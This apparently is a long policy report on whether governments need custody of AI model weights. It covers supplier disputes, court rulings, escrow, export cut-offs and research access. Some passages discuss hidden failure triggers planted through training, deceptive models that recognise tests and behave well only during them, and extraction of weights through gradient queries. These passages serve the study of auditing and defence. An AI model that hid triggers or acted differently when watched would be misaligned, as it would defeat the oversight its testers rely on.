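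The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test every new Claude model before use, with prompts that resemble the real work. If 3,000 such prompts produce no failures, and they are a fair sample of later use, the true failure rate is probably below 0.1 per cent (95 per cent confidence). A rate that low is reassuring for an analyst who asks 50 questions a day. But if a developer had trained the model to fail when a prompt mentioned a certain country or weapon, the testers would miss the flaw unless their prompts happened to mention that country or weapon.

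The government's worry therefore has some technical basis, although it applies to every closed model. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it offered no evidence that Anthropic had sabotaged anything or planned to. Holding the weights would help a little, because specialists could search the model's internals for hidden triggers. Deep remote access or an inspection at the developer's offices would allow the same search, but the search cannot guarantee that a model has no hidden triggers.

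### Permission to use the model

After delivering Claude Gov, Anthropic could not technically enforce its two limits on the model or see whether the Pentagon respected them. The California court calls the usage policy a purely contractual limit. The Pentagon could therefore already try, in practice, to use Claude for surveillance of Americans, though it did not have permission. Having a second copy of the weights would not have changed that.

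Holding the weights changes who is answerable for breaking the developer's terms. The Pentagon's platform partners had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, so if the Pentagon had ignored the limits, Anthropic could have taken action against those partners. A partner facing that risk might stop the service to protect itself. If the government runs the model on its own machines under a direct licence, no intermediary can stop the service.

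Under American law, a developer that accuses the federal government of breaking a contract or infringing a copyright can generally claim money but can't get a court order to stop the government. If the government had its own copy of the weights, it could therefore go beyond its licence and pay compensation later. Planning on this would be unwise, because other developers would notice and be less willing to hand over their weights.

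Buying permission in advance is simpler than holding the weights. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. The agreements the Pentagon announced with other companies in May allow any "lawful operational use". It got the permission it wanted by changing suppliers and, as far as the published terms show, did not need to hold the new models' weights.

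### Withheld updates

A government that holds a copy of the weights has only that version of the model, and a developer that refuses to cooperate can stop sending new ones. To update a Claude model, Anthropic has to train a new model and replace the old one, because it can't patch a model the way a company patches ordinary software.

Even if the government had kept every Claude Gov file it received, it would not have had Mythos, a newer model that it soon had reason to want from the company it had excluded. On 7 April, five weeks after the formal designations, Anthropic announced a project to use Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. Ten days later, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed how they might work together on it. News reports cited by the California court said that the NSA and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos at about that time.

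The Pentagon decides when to install a new model, so it can protect itself from a poisoned update by keeping the version it has already tested. But it then falls behind, just as it would if the developer withheld updates. A government that distrusts its supplier must choose between an ageing model and a new one it can't fully check. Having a second supplier makes that choice easier, but holding the old weights does not.

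| What the developer does | Isolated contractor-hosted copy | Government custody | What else would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches off the running model | Protects, if no key, filter or licence check depends on the developer | Protects, on the same condition | A right to keep using a delivered version |
| Trains the model to refuse | Does not help | Helps only with the right and skill to retrain | A version made for government users |
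| Withholds legal permission | Does not help, and the contractor may stop the service | Does not help, though no contractor can stop the service | A broader licence or another supplier |
| Withholds updates | Does not help | Does not help | A contract for future versions or another supplier |

### What the two courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes. The cases were about whether he could exclude the company, and neither court had to decide whether the government could take its weights or force it to supply a model.

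Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. The statute at issue defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national-security system. Lin held that a company that openly insists on contract terms does not fit that definition. She also held that the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements and had given it no chance to respond first. She stressed that the Pentagon remains free to choose its suppliers.

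Lin also saw a contradiction in Hegseth's threat to invoke the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security and not as a threat to it. The contradiction is less complete than she suggests, because a government can depend on a supplier it distrusts, and the dependence makes the distrust more serious. Michael's email to Amodei on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, is harder to explain, because it said the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

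The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September in case No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the 2-1 majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The statute in that case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, training a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulation whatever the developer's reason. Katsas wrote that he did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions".

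According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority relied on Anthropic's control over training, the possibility of updates, and past refusals that Anthropic had since resolved. The majority also mentioned the dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Katsas concluded Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

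The two courts seem to disagree about whether Anthropic can enforce its limits through technology. The California court wrote that it can't, and the D.C. majority wrote that it can. The difference is mostly about timing, because Anthropic has no access to a model it has already delivered but can train the next one however it likes. The majority's point about training is stronger than its point about updates, because an update to Claude Gov is a whole new model that the Pentagon tests and may decline to install.

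In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that Congress meant to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being designated a national-security threat. Her warning is plausible because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The statute also requires the secretary to find that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. But the majority readily accepted his findings on both.

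The D.C. ruling does not address custody, but its reasoning suggests that custody would not have helped. The majority accepted that the danger lay in how Anthropic had trained Claude. The effects of that training would be present in every copy of the weights, including one held by the government. The ruling does strengthen the government's bargaining position, because a developer that fears exclusion may grant broader permission or supply a version with fewer refusals. The government would get neither by holding a copy of the weights.

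Neither ruling is necessarily final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of 20 November the court had not decided, and Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*). The government was also expected to appeal against the California ruling (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).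 In the meantime, the exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld remains in force (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*).

### What a government could compel

Hegseth chose to exclude Anthropic and did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so these cases did not test how far the Act reaches. Its main power is to let the president require companies to accept national defence orders and fill them before others. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities. The Act's reach probably differs depending on whether the government wants a developer to supply its model, hand over the weights or retrain the model.

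The government's case is strongest when it demands continued supply of a model that the developer already sells. It could use the Act to put its own orders ahead of commercial ones. It is less clear whether it could override the developer's terms of use. The Commerce Department's regulations generally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale". Anthropic could argue that its two limits were such terms, since they had applied to the Pentagon from the start. The government could reply that a usage policy does not count as terms of sale under the regulations, or the department could change its rules.

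An order for the weights would be harder to defend. The same regulations let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and a developer that offers only remote access could say that it has never sold weights. Anthropic would find that harder, since it already delivers models to run inside classified networks. It could still argue that a copy the government may open and keep is a different product. The Act of 1950 also contained a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. The president can't simply seize the weights without authority from Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills because Congress had not authorised it. Congress could pass a law allowing the government to take weights, and the government would then probably have to pay for what it took.

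The government might not need the developer's copy. If a cloud company already hosts the model on a classified network, the government could order that company to keep the service running. The Act protects companies from damages for obeying an order, which might reassure a host that feared a lawsuit from the developer. The order would preserve only the current version of the model, but holding the weights would preserve no more than that.

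Compelled retraining has the weakest basis. The government would be ordering a company to make a product it doesn't sell and believes is unsafe. The company would probably object that choosing what its model says is a form of speech. Lin's ruling leaves that question open because the ruling concerns Anthropic's public statements. Even a valid order would be hard to enforce, because officials would struggle to tell whether unwilling engineers had done their best. A government that distrusts a developer and fears hidden flaws in its model would also gain little by forcing that developer to train another.

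A government that could get only the weights would have to retrain the model itself, with the chips and staff described above. It would also lack the developer's help in understanding how the model fails.

An allied government can't use the Defense Production Act against an American developer, and its business is usually worth less to the developer than the Pentagon's. It should therefore settle the terms before it depends on a model. It could ask for the right to keep running any version it has received, a version suited to its lawful work, and permission to fine-tune that version on its own machines. If the developer won't allow fine-tuning, the ally can at least test beforehand which of its tasks the model refuses, and use an open-weight model for those.

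## How can access survive a developer's failure or a foreign cut-off?

A government can get through most interruptions without holding the weights. It needs a second supplier's model already working on its networks, and the right to keep running the first supplier's model until it has switched. Allies of the United States are in a harder position because the US government can order American developers to cut off foreign users, as it did with one developer in June 2026. A second American supplier may then offer little help.

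### Five ways to lose a model

A developer can go bankrupt, change owners, retire a model, suffer an outage or attack, or receive an order from its own government to stop. The entries in the table are rough estimates, except the 19 days, which is how long the June cut-off lasted for most users.

| Cause | Warning | Likely gap | What fills it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insolvency | Weeks or months of bad news | None if the business keeps running, permanent if nobody buys it | A hosted copy whose licence survives |
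| Sale to a new owner | Usually months | None until the contract ends | The existing contract |
| Retirement of a model | Usually months | None if users switch in time | The developer's next model |
| Outage or attack | None | Hours or days | A second data centre or supplier |
| Order by the home state | None | 19 days in June 2026, possibly indefinite | A model outside that state's reach |

A bankrupt American company can usually keep operating while it reorganises under court supervision, and a developer's creditors would want to keep its customers. But a developer that could not pay the cloud bills for serving its model might go offline within weeks. *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), the University of Surrey's summary of a white paper by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, points to the fragile finances of some frontier developers. The white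 paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

A copy on a contractor's machines would keep running through the developer's bankruptcy, but the licence might not survive, because American law lets a bankrupt company reject many contracts that are still in progress. Section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code lets customers who hold a licence to intellectual property keep using it for the rest of the contract's term if they keep paying, though they can't make the company provide support or new versions. A government licensed to run the weights has a good claim to this protection, but one that only buys the model's answers over the internet has far fewer rights to keep.

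A company that buys a developer normally keeps the service going, because it wants the customers. When the contract ends, though, the new owner may raise the price or give up defence work. The United States can block a foreign purchase of an American developer on security grounds. An ally can't, so it should ask for a clause that extends its licence if the developer is sold.

The easiest loss of access to plan for is a developer retiring a model. A copy of the weights is then useful mainly to an agency that needs one exact version, for example because a safety approval covers only that version. A contract for longer support would meet the same need.

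An outage is too short for escrow to help, because switching to another data centre or an already connected supplier is faster than starting up a stored copy. An attacker who corrupted the weights could cause a longer gap in access. The developer would then need a clean backup with a known fingerprint, but the government would not have to store it.

### How long a replacement takes

A government can protect its access by having several suppliers, but only if a replacement is ready. In February 2026, when the Pentagon was threatening to exclude Anthropic, people familiar with the dispute told Defense One that it could take three months or longer to get an equally powerful tool onto the classified networks. Some estimated that replacing Anthropic's Claude would take twelve months or more. Staff would have to reconfigure the data they feed into the model, work out again how to share data in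 real time with the intelligence agencies, and check that the new model behaved as the military expected.

A defence official was more hopeful and expected more frontier models before the summer, though that estimate was for GenAI.mil, which handles unclassified work. The Pentagon says that moving about 90 per cent of the classified work took a little over six months, which is between the two estimates.

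Claude kept running during those six months, so the military always had a model. After a sudden cut-off, it would have had to wait for the replacement. A government therefore needs a model to use during the months of switching, and the best choice is the one its staff already use. It can secure this with a contract that lets the cloud company keep running the delivered version. The government could also keep a second model installed and approved at all times, which costs more but shortens the switch to days.

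American policy now calls for both kinds of protection. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, tells defence and intelligence agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's approval. They may do so "through contractual clauses or other means". It also gave them 120 days, until 3 October, to change their purchasing rules so that they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) blames the previous administration's policy for "dangerous single-vendor dependencies".

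The memorandum lets agencies customise AI technology or develop their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. It doesn't direct them to hold model weights. An agency could cite the permission to justify holding weights, but it would first have to explain why a contract was not enough.

### An escrowed copy, step by step

Software customers have used escrow for decades. A company that buys a program usually receives a version it can run but not the source code, the text that programmers need to repair it. Under an escrow agreement, the supplier deposits the source code with an agent, who hands it over if the supplier fails. For programs that run on the supplier's servers, some agents also hold the passwords to its cloud account, so they can keep the service running there.

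Escrow is less useful for a language model than for ordinary software, because competent programmers can maintain a product for years from its source code, while weights give an operator one fixed version. An escrowed model mainly gives the operator time to move to another one.

The developer first encrypts and deposits a package with everything an outsider would need to run the model: the full-size weights, a description of the architecture, the program that turns text into tokens, the serving software with every library it uses, and instructions. The agent could store the package and the key together, but release would be faster if the government kept the encrypted package on its own machines and the agent held only the key.

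Next, somebody has to check that the deposit runs. Opening the files proves little, because one missing library can make the whole package useless. A proper test loads the model on clean machines that can't reach the developer, using only what is in the package. The tester then compares the model's score on a fixed set of questions with that of the developer's live service. Comparing answers word for word wouldn't work, because different chips round numbers slightly differently, and one changed token can alter everything after it. On 1,000 questions, the score of a model that gets about 80 per cent right will vary by about 2.5 percentage points either way through chance, so a larger drop should make the tester suspicious.

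The test is harder to arrange if the developer's serving software runs only on Google's or Amazon's own chips, because the agent would have to rent the chips from Google or Amazon. If that company might also withdraw the service, the deposit should include a second version of the software that runs on Nvidia chips.

The contract must then define when the agent releases the key. Suitable conditions include a shutdown longer than a stated number of days and the end of support without a successor. American courts often refuse to enforce clauses that take effect merely because a company has filed for bankruptcy, so tying release to the developer's failure to provide the service is safer. In a typical software agreement, the customer notifies the agent, the developer gets time to object, and an arbitrator settles any dispute. A military headquarters can't wait weeks for an arbitrator, so its contract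 could have the agent release the key first and let the arbitrator decide afterwards whether the government must delete its copy.

The government also needs a licence that takes effect when it signs the contract, with a promise not to use the copy before release, because a right that first arises after a bankruptcy would be easier for creditors to challenge. The licence should name the agencies that may use the model, let a contractor host it, and state whether the government may fine-tune it.

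After the weights are released, the agency still needs chips, cleared staff and a security approval before it can use the model. If it starts on these only after release, the process could take as long as switching suppliers. It can instead reserve machines with a contractor, get the package approved in advance and rehearse the start-up once a year.

The last element is refresh. Each time the developer replaces the model, it has to deposit the new version, and somebody has to test it again. If the developer deposits a new version every three months and the government needs one month to start it, the copy will be between one and four months old when the first user sees it.

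Standing custody, in which the government holds a usable copy from the start, avoids the release procedure and most of the delay. But a thief could use a stolen copy, whereas a sealed package is useless without its key. The extra speed is worth having only where users can't wait days for a release, and a contractor-hosted copy with a right of continued use already serves most of those users.

### How long a frozen copy keeps its lead

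Any stored copy should be compared with the open-weight models that a government could download for free. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average since January. If that lag stays constant, the best open-weight model will always be as capable as the best closed model was four months earlier. A closed model stored while it is the best available would therefore be matched by an open-weight model four months later, however fast the field is moving.

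The result depends entirely on the lag, and other ways of measuring it give longer ones.

| Age of the frozen copy | Compared with the best open model, if the lag is 4 months | If it is 6 months | If it is 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 4 months ahead | 6 months ahead | 9 months ahead |
| 4 months | Level | 2 months ahead | 5 months ahead |
| 6 months | 2 months behind | Level | 3 months ahead |
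| 12 months | 8 months behind | 6 months behind | 3 months behind |

Epoch AI's estimate that open models lag closed ones by four months rests on a generous test. Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the benchmark results, recalculated each model's score, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

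For example, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.0 on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2026, scores 148.2, and Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores 151.6. A government that had kept a copy of GPT-5 from its release day would have stayed ahead of the Kimi models for more than eight months, or for less than six if K2.5's slightly lower score counts as catching up.

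Public benchmarks may also overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train for. Testers often run Chinese models through outside companies to keep their questions private, and faulty hosting by those companies may explain some of the difference. Epoch AI adds that leading closed developers sometimes hold back their best models, which would make the true gap larger.

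All of these figures give the age of the closed model that today's best open model can match, but a government with a frozen copy wants to know how long open models will take to match today's closed frontier. The two periods are equal only if the lag is constant. Epoch AI's average lag rose from three months in its October 2025 study to four in May 2026, and if the lag keeps growing, a frozen copy will keep its lead for longer than the table shows.

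For a government planning an escrow, a six-month lag is therefore a more sensible assumption than a four-month one. If a new copy is deposited every three months and takes one month to start, it would be two to five months ahead of the best open model on its first day of use. With a four-month lag, it would be zero to three months ahead.

The lag also doesn't include the time needed to put the open model to work. An agency that switched to one would have to rebuild its data connections and test the model, just as it would with another closed model. Any add-on it had trained on secret documents for the old model would not fit the new one. A frozen copy of the model already in use avoids these problems for as long as the agency keeps it, so a six-month-old copy might be better during an emergency even if a newly released open model scored higher. An agency can remove most of this advantage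 by installing an open model in advance and letting its staff practise with it.

A government may also distrust the best open models because they are Chinese. It can run them on an isolated network so they can't send anything to Beijing, but it can't prove that a model has no hidden trigger. Excluding Chinese models would lengthen the lag, probably by a lot. *How far behind are open models* gets much the same results since mid-2024 when it counts only Chinese models, which suggests that Chinese developers have largely set the pace. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, nine points below GPT-5, which came out two days later. Mistral's Large 4 is newer and European, but it ranks below several other open-weight models.

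Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, warns in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026) that a single figure for the gap doesn't show which abilities open models lack. In cyber operations, they trailed closed models by six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The UK AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months, down from a previous six to ten, as The Decoder reports in *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Averages also don't show sudden jumps. The institute counts Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has observed. A copy frozen just after such a jump may keep its lead for longer than usual.

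Even so, open models are already good enough for serious cyber work. Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Epoch AI found that a later version, GLM-5.3, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

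### The cut-off of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

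The order required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or re-exporting the two models or transferring them within a country, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The department relied partly on its power to stop goods reaching the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, but it applied the requirement to everyone abroad, including allies. It also treated remote access to a model as an export, although in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 it had taken the view that using software on a distant server was not an export if no code or technology was transferred.

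The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor flaws, which weaker models could also find. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft lost access too. Buying one model through several cloud companies therefore gives no protection against an order to its developer.

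The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and a set of American organisations regained access to the model. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still arranging their access with the government, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

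Allied governments were among those affected. The European Union negotiated for weeks over access to Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Cyber defenders in partner countries also lost access.

Legal action was too slow to help. Legion, a company whose developers in Canada had lost access, sued on 23 June, as SC Media UK reports, and the government lifted the controls a week later. A contract for uninterrupted service would not have protected an ally either, because Anthropic would still have had to obey the order.

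Custody would not have helped much either. An ally would have had to obtain the weights of Fable 5 in the three days between its release and the order. It could more plausibly have held an older Claude model, but the order did not cover Anthropic's other models, so anyone could still use those remotely. A copy of an older model would have helped if Washington had cut off every model.

A broader order could cover several developers. That same month, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, so two leading American developers were restricting access at once. Holding back new models is milder than withdrawing existing ones, but an ally that had chosen OpenAI as its alternative to Anthropic would still have had to wait for both companies' newest models.

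### What an ally can arrange in advance

Since 2023, every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index has come from the United States. An ally that wants the best model therefore depends on a supplier subject to US government orders. Some remedies that work well when a developer goes bankrupt work poorly when the US government orders it to cut off access.

| Remedy | If the developer fails | If Washington orders a cut-off | Main drawback |
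|---|---|---|---|
| Second American supplier | Works, if already installed | Fails if the order covers both | Cost of keeping two models approved |
| Open-weight fallback | Works | Works, once downloaded | Months behind, and the best are Chinese |
| Escrowed copy | Works after release and start-up | Doubtful, as release may need an American licence | Needs regular refreshing and rehearsal |
| Standing custody | Works at once | Works for versions already delivered | Developer and Washington must agree beforehand |
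| National model | Works, unless the national developer fails | Works | High cost, with a lasting lag |

Escrow is weak protection against a home-state order. An American agent would have to obey Washington and withhold the key. A Swiss or British agent would be harder for Washington to compel, but the June order covered transfers within a country as well as exports, and handing over a key might count as a covered transfer. An ally should therefore ask for an American licence that covers both the deposit and the later release, and get it before any crisis.

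Microsoft has offered European customers something similar for ordinary software. In 2025, when transatlantic relations were tense, the company promised to challenge in court any government order to suspend its services in Europe, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. It also promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the legal right to use them if a court made it suspend those services. A developer could do the same with model weights, but the US government would be more likely to object because it regards them as a security matter.

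Standing custody is stronger, because an ally that already has the weights and the keys can keep running the model whatever Washington orders. This may even be lawful, since the June letter required a licence for exports, re-exports and transfers, and running a legally obtained copy is not obviously any of these, though passing it to another ministry might be. But to get the copy, the ally would need the developer's consent and probably an export licence. The Biden administration wrote a rule in January 2025 that controlled the export of model weights. The Trump administration does not enforce that rule, but the department's conduct in June suggests that it would want a say.

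Britain is an example of how an ally has reacted. Before the cut-off, the minister Luke Pollard said that the government dealt with such dependence by cooperating with allies, working with industry and investing at home, as Allison reports in the UK Defence Journal. By the end of June, Prime Minister Keir Starmer had asked Trump to put Britain on a list of countries with approved access and been refused, according to *Britain needs domestic AI power now or risks becoming a US vassal* (Holly, 2026), an opinion piece that is the only source here for that claim. Also in June, a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced that they would design Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model", according to RUSI.

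Woodward and Rogoyski consider a British frontier model impossible, given how much money and talent the United States and China invest. They would rather Britain run frontier AI on its own soil, record the loss of access as a risk in national plans and purchasing terms, and negotiate guarantees between governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. The United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn’t try to build its own frontier AI* likewise opposes a national frontier model.

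A national model can be useful without being at the frontier. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 chips, which several European states could afford. A British model of that quality would protect against a cut-off, but so would a downloaded copy of Large 4, at a small fraction of the cost. The main reasons to build a British model are to keep skilled people at home and to be able to produce the next version if foreign developers stop publishing their weights.

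Open-weight models also have a political weakness. The United States has reportedly considered restricting the use of Chinese open models at home. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that if it asked its allies to do the same, it would control both an ally's main supply and its fallback. Copies the ally had already downloaded would still work, but using them would mean defying the United States.

Guarantees between governments would cost little, but they depend on continued goodwill, and an ally is trying to insure against losing it. The EU had an offer of Mythos and lost it within days. Access can also shrink without a government order. Anthropic did not give Britain's AI Security Institute its Mythos 5.1 model for testing before its 1 September release, although it gave similar American organisations access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety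 testing body*, which cites the Financial Times. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency still had no access later that month.

An ally should therefore first install the best open-weight model it trusts, which it can do without anyone's permission, and test it on the work it can't interrupt. For most office tasks, that model will probably be enough to get through a cut-off of weeks or months. If it fails on an essential task, such as defending military networks against an attacker who has a frontier model, the ally has a specific reason to ask for custody of a closed model. It would also have to negotiate for new versions, because a single copy would probably lose its lead over open models in cyber work within about half a year.

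## Does independent research need a copy of the weights?

Most independent research does not require a copy of a closed model's weights. Researchers need deeper and longer access than developers now give outsiders, but a service on the developer's servers could provide nearly all of it, and open-weight models already support much of the published work. A copy is hardest to replace when the developer does not want a question studied, or when researchers want to repeat an experiment on a model the developer has retired.

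### What researchers want from a model

Unlike a release test, much research has no deadline or list of dangers to check. A researcher may spend a year working out how a model stores facts, or retrain it dozens of times to see how bad behaviour learned on one task spreads to others. Some researchers look for behaviour that the model shows only outside tests. Others want to repeat a published experiment, perhaps years later.

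In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) made an early attempt to find out what access independent research requires. They analysed 66 papers on AI safety, interviewed 12 researchers, and sorted access into five kinds: sending queries, fine-tuning, inspecting internals, modifying internals, and having background information such as the training data.

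Company researchers wrote 37 of the papers and used their employers' models in 26 of them. Academics wrote 18, and 10 of those relied on open models. None of the 44 papers on interpretability (how a model works inside) or alignment (getting it to behave as people intend) relied solely on a developer's public programming interface. The sample began with papers from five companies and research groups, so it probably overstates industry's share. Still, seven of the interviewees, all academics, said access largely determined which projects they took up.

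The survey is now three years old. In 2023 most interpretability research used toy models, some with only four attention heads (the components that move information between words). The interviewees thought no method was ready for the largest models. Researchers now run interpretability methods on models with 70 billion parameters, so more of them have a use for the internals of a large closed model.

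Testers want those internals partly to detect hidden behaviour. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a deceptive model may recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. The model's written reasoning only sometimes reveals this. With white-box access, testers can look for signs of recognition in the activations and change those activations to see whether the behaviour changes. The problem is real, though Apollo has a commercial interest in deeper access because it sells this kind of testing.

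The depth of access researchers need depends on their question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small networks, called probes, to distinguish lies from honest replies by four open models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. They gave the probes the text of each reply, then the word probabilities, then the model's hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output. Only that first hidden layer made a crucial difference. Access to more layers did not always help the probes detect kinds of lies that were absent from their training data.

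In a second experiment, on small classifiers, the probe had to detect a developer who passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Access to the model's internals was decisive. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier contest in which a team with the weights and training data discovered a model's hidden objective, while a team limited to remote queries did not. Because the successful team had both, it is unclear whether the weights or the training data made the difference.

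### Which operations a remote service could offer

Nearly all of this research consists of four operations on the model. The table lists what a service could return for each while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

| Operation | What researchers use it for | What the service could return | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading activations | Finding out what the model represents but doesn't say | A trained probe and its score | Raw activations are bulky and reveal the architecture |
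| Computing gradients | Finding the inputs or weights that most affect an answer | The finished attack, or a ranking | Raw gradients can reveal the weights |
| Editing activations or weights | Testing whether a component causes a behaviour | The edited model's answers | Each edited copy may occupy its own chips |
| Fine-tuning | Seeing how further training changes behaviour | Access to the retrained version | Training can remove safeguards |

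A researcher who may request any gradient can use the results to copy the model's weights. Suppose one layer multiplies its input *x* by a matrix of weights *W* to produce the output *y* = *Wx*. The researcher can ask how the first number in *y* changes with each number in *x*, and the answer is the first row of *W*. If the matrix has 8,192 rows, the researcher can copy all of it with 8,192 requests, and a program could go through the whole model in this way.

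A service can avoid large downloads by doing the analysis where the model runs and sending back only the result. A simple probe computes *p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where *h* is the list of activations at one layer, *w* and *b* are numbers learned from examples, and σ converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters has 80 layers, and *h* contains 8,192 numbers. At two bytes per number, downloading the activations passed between layers takes about 1.3 megabytes per token, or 13 GB for a text of 10,000 tokens. The trained probe takes up 16 kilobytes.

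The service could also limit how much data leaves it each day. At 1 GB a day, copying the 2.1 TB of Mistral Large 4's full-size weights would take almost six years, and the 610 GB version would take 20 months. Several researchers working together could do it faster, so the limit would have to apply to their combined total.

A cap protects the weights better than it protects other secrets. One researcher told Bucknall and Trager that an outsider could map where a model handles a piece of information without seeing any of the actual numbers. Another said, in effect, that such a map would still reveal how many layers the model has and how large they are, which developers often treat as a trade secret. Developers would have to accept some leakage or limit this kind of access to people who have signed a confidentiality agreement.

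A researcher can edit a component of the model without being able to see its weights. For example, she might ask the service to set one attention head to zero and compare the model's answers before and after. For fine-tuning, the service could keep a small add-on for each project instead of a full copy of the model.

In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) recommend fine-tuning services partly because a developer that discovers abuse can close the service, whereas it can't recall a copy of the weights. They also point out a drawback of excessive caution. If today's models are fairly safe and later ones are not, now is the time to do safety research, and researchers who wait years for access will miss that opportunity.

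A service supports only the operations its designers thought of, and new research often needs others. One interviewee said in 2023 that for interpretability "you'd need everything", including full access to the code. When a service isn't enough, the researcher can work at the developer's offices with an employee's tools, or in what Brundage and colleagues call a clean room, an isolated environment for analysing sensitive information. The same arrangement suits government testers.

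### What the existing services can do

The best-documented recent service lets researchers study only open models. In May and June 2025, Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany ran a trial of eDIF, a European version of the US National Deep Inference Fabric. Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025) describe in *eDIF* how 16 researchers from seven countries used it. The researchers wrote experiments on their own computers, marking where they wanted to read or change the model's activations. The software sent each experiment to Ansbach, carried it out on a model already running there, and returned the results.

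The researchers could trace which internal steps led to an answer, copy activations from one run into another, and train simple probes. By late June the server had handled more than 700 requests on its busiest day. Few users gave feedback, but about half of those who did thought the service saved them 10 to 30 per cent of their time.

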